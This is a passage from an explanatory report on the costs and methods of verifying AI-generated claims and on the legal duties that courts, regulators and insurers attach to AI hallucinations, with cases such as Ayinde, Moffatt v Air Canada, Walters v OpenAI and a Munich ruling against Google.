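Suppose checking a claim takes someone ten minutes and costs $10, the checker catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through costs $5,000. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80, well above its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, the check is worth only $4. It breaks even at an error rate of 0.25%.

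The loss from an error should include harm to other people. If the Crown Prosecution Service had counted only its own embarrassment over the non-existent *R v J*, it would have left out the harm to the boy whose lawyers had to look for the case.

As errors become rarer, finding each one takes more work. On average, a checker must examine 1/(p × d) claims to catch one error. With the same $10 check and 80% detection rate, the costs are:

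| Error rate per claim | Chance that a 40-claim report has no errors | Checks per error caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 25 | $250 |
| 2% | 45% | 63 | $625 |
| 0.5% | 82% | 250 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 1,250 | $12,500 |

The table assumes that people stay equally careful, but someone who has opened a thousand correct sources may start to skim. If their detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, the cost of catching an error in the last row would double to $25,000. The mammogram experiment is consistent with this, since its radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, but it had no comparison group that didn't see them. An organisation can measure its own detection rate by planting a few known errors, as the medical trials did. It can then remove any that its checkers miss before releasing the work.

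Checking a random sample of answers can also estimate an error rate. As with a closed-book test, if 300 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

This reasoning assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker catches only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is probably below 1.25%. Even at a rate of 1%, about a third of 40-claim reports would contain at least one error.

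### What people say about their checking

Surveys suggest that many people do not check AI answers. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), the EY AI Sentiment Index found that fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content (27% in Germany). The same paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking it. More than half reported mistakes at work caused by relying on it too much.

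EY and KPMG sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit when companies worry about unchecked output. The figures may still be accurate, and a university took part in the KPMG study. A bigger problem is that "checking" can mean anything from rereading a paragraph to opening every source. Employees may also exaggerate how much they check, because it sounds responsible, and they can report only mistakes that somebody noticed. The figures are reasonable evidence that unchecked use is common, but they don't measure how many hours organisations spend checking or how many errors it prevents.

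Self-reports of checking can also be hard to interpret. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, while those who had never seen one rated theirs at 2.8. The paper attributes the difference to bad experiences, which may be right, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. The study also found that 81.6% of the students knew that submitting hallucinated cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

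### A firm with a policy and trained staff

The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger had a policy and a training programme when it filed a brief with false quotations in January 2026. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), described what happened in an order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*.

1. On 22 January, the firm filed the brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery, in a dispute over legal fees.
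2. On 27 January, the other side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.
3. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief acknowledged that he had used a generative AI tool to revise it. He admitted that he had not verified the citations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.
4. He also filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.
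5. On 29 January, after the other side objected again, he insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who run a company nearly always have a financial interest in its success. According to the order, that idea does not appear in the decision, which is about using a company's money for personal benefit. The case is real, so looking up its name would not have revealed the error.

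The order confirms the false quotations and the inadequate correction. The details about the firm's safeguards come from *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of the judge's later opinion of 13 November. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal AI training. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics course before the brief was filed. A policy from July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness.

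The lawyer was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without checking them himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also records.

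The policy required a review, but nothing stopped a lawyer from filing without one. Training did not help, since the man who skipped the review knew the risk well enough to teach it. A firm could make the check a condition of filing, for example by requiring someone to attach the passage from the decision to every quotation. Nobody could have done this for the invented quotations, because there was no passage to attach.

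This is a single failure, and nobody outside the firm knows how many errors its policy prevented. The trial with trained physicians had no untrained group, so it doesn't measure how much training helped. The evidence shows that training doesn't guarantee careful checking, but not that training is useless.

Other firms have had similar failures. In Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, a lawyer explains that he sent an AI-drafted motion to an associate for fact-checking. He looked at the cited cases in general terms but "did not double check the quotations", and false ones remained. His firm already had AI policies. The law firm Gordon Rees added a policy on checking citations after one of its lawyers filed fabricated ones in 2025. An opponent has since accused the firm of filing fabricated citations again, according to Above the Law's *Am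 Law 100 Firm Accused of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026).

Adding reviewers helps only if each of them checks the answers. If two people each catch 80% of errors independently, together they will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person skips the check because they assume the first has done it, the pair will miss 20%, the same as one person alone.

### Ways to control errors

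An organisation can check every claim, check a sample, use another model to find suspicious claims, or restrict what staff may use AI for. The next table compares the three kinds of checking for 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong. It uses the earlier assumptions of $10 per check, an 80% detection rate and $5,000 for each error that gets through.

| Method | Claims a person checks | Cost of checking | Errors left | Total cost, including errors |
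|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | $0 | 20 | $100,000 |
| Random 25% sample | 250 | $2,500 | 16 | $82,500 |
| Second model flags claims, person checks the flags | 41 | $410 | 6.5 | $32,900 |
| Person checks every claim | 1,000 | $10,000 | 4 | $30,000 |

The figures for the second model come from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). The researchers inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct.

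Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than the test excerpts, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. But even if nine in ten flags were false, a person would need to check only about 169 claims instead of 1,000. The table also leaves out the cost of running the model, which took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

Under these assumptions, checking every claim is better if an error costs more than about $3,800. The second model may be enough for a press summary. For a court filing or a drug dose, a person should check every claim, because the model would fail to flag about one error in six.

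GPT-5 did much better in the highlighting experiment, where it had the source document, than in the legal test, where all five models struggled with subtle errors. Giving the checking model the source document is therefore likely to help. A model from a different developer may also check answers better than a second copy of the original model, which could have stored the same false fact. The physicians' traffic light used three models from different families, but the trial did not test whether using different families mattered.

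Checking a sample of claims is a poor way to remove errors, but it can reveal that a batch contains many of them. If a person checks 25% of the claims and catches 80% of the errors in that sample, each error in the batch has a 20% chance of being caught. If 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is about 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰), and the organisation can then check the rest. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 36%. When a second model is used to flag errors, a person can estimate how many it misses by checking a sample of the claims it did not flag.

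The right amount of checking also depends on how the model produced the claim. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, but only a 25% sample of details that a tool has extracted from a paper it retrieved. Nobody has tested this teaching advice in a trial. Varying the amount of checking makes sense because the two kinds of claim have very different error rates, but a 25% sample may be too small when a single wrong figure could do serious harm.

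Restricting the use of language models removes the need for checking only if people obey. ComplexDiscovery reports on a law firm that told a court it had a policy against using AI to draft legal documents. The firm had filed a brief that cited four fabricated cases and listed three of its lawyers. A complete ban also means losing a model's useful answers, and it gives staff who break it a reason to hide their AI use from reviewers. A narrower rule, such as a ban on citing anything the author has not opened, lets people use a model to find possible sources. A reviewer can enforce this rule by asking the author for the source, without knowing whether anyone used AI.

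## What courts, regulators and insurers require

An organisation can decide how carefully to check a press summary, but judges have made checking court filings a legal duty.

### The duty to verify

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five precedents that did not exist. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide temporary housing during a review, when the actual wording is "may". In the other, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

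The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, and it does not depend on how the model arrived at a citation. The judges did not consider the duty new, because lawyers were already responsible for a trainee's work and for information they got from the internet.

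The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure everyone complies, and the court can ask in future cases whether they have done so. The Delaware judge who fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger did not penalise the firm, but in a similar case an English court could at least question a firm's leaders.

Penalties range from public criticism and costs orders to up to two years in prison for contempt of court. A person is in contempt only if they know that the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings. But the judges warned that public criticism alone would rarely be sufficient, and that courts should usually refer such lawyers to their regulator.

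American federal courts already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. Several courts have now added specific rules:

- **Florida:** Since an amendment of 28 May 2026, lawyers must certify that every legal authority they cite exists and is accurate, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*.
- **Connecticut:** Lawyers and people representing themselves must verify any citations and evidence that generative AI produced. Those who don't could lose their case as a penalty, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports.
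- **Tenth Circuit:** This federal appeals court requires human review of every filing that uses AI, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.
- **Pennsylvania:** A committee that advises the state's Supreme Court was still considering a verification rule in November, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

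Florida's rule is probably the easiest to enforce, because it covers all citations. Under a rule limited to AI-assisted filings, a court may first have to establish that somebody used AI, which the Nebraska Supreme Court did not manage to do in *State v. Smith*.

England has no equivalent rule yet. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, made 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction on AI. Witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would disclose any such influence on their reports. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* notes that the council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use, because they are already responsible for what they file. The witness declaration is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's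 own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), so its purpose differs from fact-checking.

These recommendations aren't binding until the rule-makers adopt them, although one judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The judiciary's own guidance on AI, updated in October 2025, isn't a set of procedural rules either, but it describes a responsibility that binds lawyers through their professional codes and their duties to the court.

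### A chatbot's promise to a customer

Unlike lawyers, most people who rely on a chatbot have no professional duty to check its answers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this.

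Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure. It also suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an argument highlighted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal member rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024).

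The tribunal member found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. The airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It had to pay $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but Business Law Today explains that a customer doesn't have to check one part of a website against another.

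The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place around the time of ChatGPT's release. But the reasoning applies to any software, because it depends on who offered the information to the customer.

### False statements about other people

A chatbot can also harm someone who never used it. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit by an American gun-rights group and asked for a summary. The summary it produced included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it.

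Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint.
2. **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and he had not done that either. Releasing a model that is known to make mistakes was not enough.
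3. **Harm.** Walters had suffered no loss, because the only reader had not believed the claim.

One state trial court decided this case. The result could be different for a private person whose employer believed a false answer, particularly if the developer had ignored an earlier complaint.

In Germany, a publishing group and one of its subsidiaries did better against Google in a regional court in Munich, which gave its judgment on 28 May (LG München I, 2026). On 20 January, somebody had searched for the name of the group's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to dubious practices, subscription traps and companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did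 not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should therefore have to act only once it had learned of an obvious violation. The judges had several reasons for rejecting this:

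- The summary was Google's own statement. It answered the question in its own words, with its own structure and advice, and made claims that were not on any of the linked pages.
- Links to the sources did not remove liability. Readers had no particular reason to check an answer that was complete in itself, and the feature would be much less useful if they had to open every link.
- Google could compare the summary with its sources without contacting their authors. The judges left open whether it had to do so before receiving a complaint, because the publishers had complained.
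- The people affected would otherwise have little protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims.

The judges prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In this urgent procedure, a sworn statement was enough to establish that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. Security Management reports that Google intends to appeal and has stressed that the decision is not final. No appeal ruling appears to have been issued by early December 2026. The judges accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and its factual basis was untrue. Security Management therefore overstates the decision when it reports that AI statements have no free-speech protection.

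Two differences between the Georgia and Munich cases help reconcile the rulings. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, while the publishers sought an order for Google to stop, which under German law did not require proof of fault. In the Georgia case, the warnings also reached a journalist who had the real document, whereas anyone who made the search could see Google's summary.

### The right to correct personal data

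The publishers could not use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, because it protects only natural persons. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate, and whoever is responsible for the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Correcting a customer record is straightforward, but edits to a language model can miss related facts, and unlearning may hide facts without removing them.

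The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that blocking answers to certain prompts would also block other information about him. The Austrian authority later passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base.

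The second complaint, in March 2025, came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer of two of his children, while correctly giving his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version and that web search had made newer versions more accurate. ChatGPT stopped giving the false answer, but noyb objected that the information might still be in the model.

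A wrong birthday and an invented murder may need different remedies. The model may have stored the wrong date, but it may have made up the murder while answering, which would leave no stored fact to correct. A filter could still block the murder claim, which is what matters most for Holmen.

Authorities disagree about whether a language model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that they don't, because they store abstract relationships between fragments of words, not information about identifiable people. On this view, people can exercise their data-protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the weights.

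In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in the training data, or extract their data by asking it questions. Anyone who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. The opinion guides national authorities but is not legislation.

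The experiments on stored facts fit the board's approach better, because a model that gives an obscure person's correct birthday without access to a document containing it must hold that information in some form. But neither position solves the practical problem that a developer with a legal duty to correct the weights might have no reliable way to do so.

A task force of the same board concluded in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the accuracy requirement. In the British regulator's view, the accuracy required depends on the purpose, so a tool for writing fiction can be less accurate than one for looking up facts.

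An organisation that uses a chatbot has a simpler duty. If it copies a chatbot's false statement about someone into its own personnel files, it can correct the file whether or not the model is corrected. People can also ask where an organisation got data about them, but Article 15 covers only "available" information about the source, so an organisation that recorded only "ChatGPT" would have little to disclose.

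### Accuracy and documentation under the EU AI Act

The main accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act, Article 15, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or helping judges research the law. The Act has no general requirement for chatbots to give true answers. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use. They must also prepare technical documentation, design the system to keep logs, and record where their training data came from. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee them.

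These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A law firm's ordinary research chatbot is not on the list, since the entry on legal research covers only systems for judges and similar decision-makers.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. Developers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary describes collections of data and major websites. It could help an outsider judge whether a model was likely trained on a certain kind of text, but not trace a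 particular answer to its source.

The Act also gave the Munich publishers no claim of their own. The judges pointed out that it only lets people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to their other legal remedies.

### Supplier contracts and insurance

Suppliers' contracts give customers much of the responsibility for checking output. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on output as their only source of factual information, and to evaluate it before using or sharing it. In its commercial terms, Anthropic told customers to check factual claims independently and to pass this warning on to their own users. Both companies offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over output, but not the same protection against losses from a false answer.

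Such terms divide losses between the supplier and its customer, but they don't bind a third party who never agreed to them. If Air Canada had bought its chatbot from a supplier whose contract warned of errors, the warning would not have defeated Moffatt's claim, though it could have prevented the airline from recovering the money from the supplier.

Many older liability policies don't mention AI, which can leave it unclear whether they cover a model's false answer. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, so it could exclude a claim like the Munich publishers'. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for some policies that cover company directors and professional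 errors.

Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A policy triggered only by a drop in accuracy would not cover the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 that a chatbot gives at a steady 95%. Buyers of such cover also need a reliable test of the system's original accuracy.

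Insurance policies differ in whether they exclude claims involving AI, cover defamation, or require a person to review the output, so an organisation needs to check its own. A policy that pays compensation to a lawyer's client may not cover a fine imposed on the lawyer.

### Duties that do not depend on provenance

An organisation can meet most of its duties, both binding and proposed, without knowing where a stored fact came from.

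| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Possible without the fact's origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Check legal research before using it | Binding on lawyers in England, with specific rules in some American courts | Yes, by reading the case or statute itself |
| Take reasonable care over what a chatbot tells customers | Depends on local law; *Moffatt* does not bind other courts | Yes, by comparing answers with the company's own policies |
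| Stop repeating a false statement after a complaint | Google is subject to the Munich order, which is not final | Usually, by checking the evidence and blocking the statement |
| Correct personal data | Binding under the GDPR, but authorities disagree about weights | Yes for the organisation's own records; changing the weights is up to the developer |
| Disclose the source of personal data | Binding, but limited to available information | Only partly, because there may be no source to disclose |
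| State the accuracy of a high-risk system | Binding on developers from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by testing the system |
| Declare AI's influence on a witness statement | Recommended in England | Yes, by recording how the witness prepared it |

A supporting document satisfies the duty to check and helps the lawyer explain any error that gets through. English judges deciding on a penalty consider how the false material reached the court and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. A lawyer who has kept a copy of each source, with the date and the name of the person who read it, can give that explanation. The prosecutor who cited *R v J* could offer only the name of another case.
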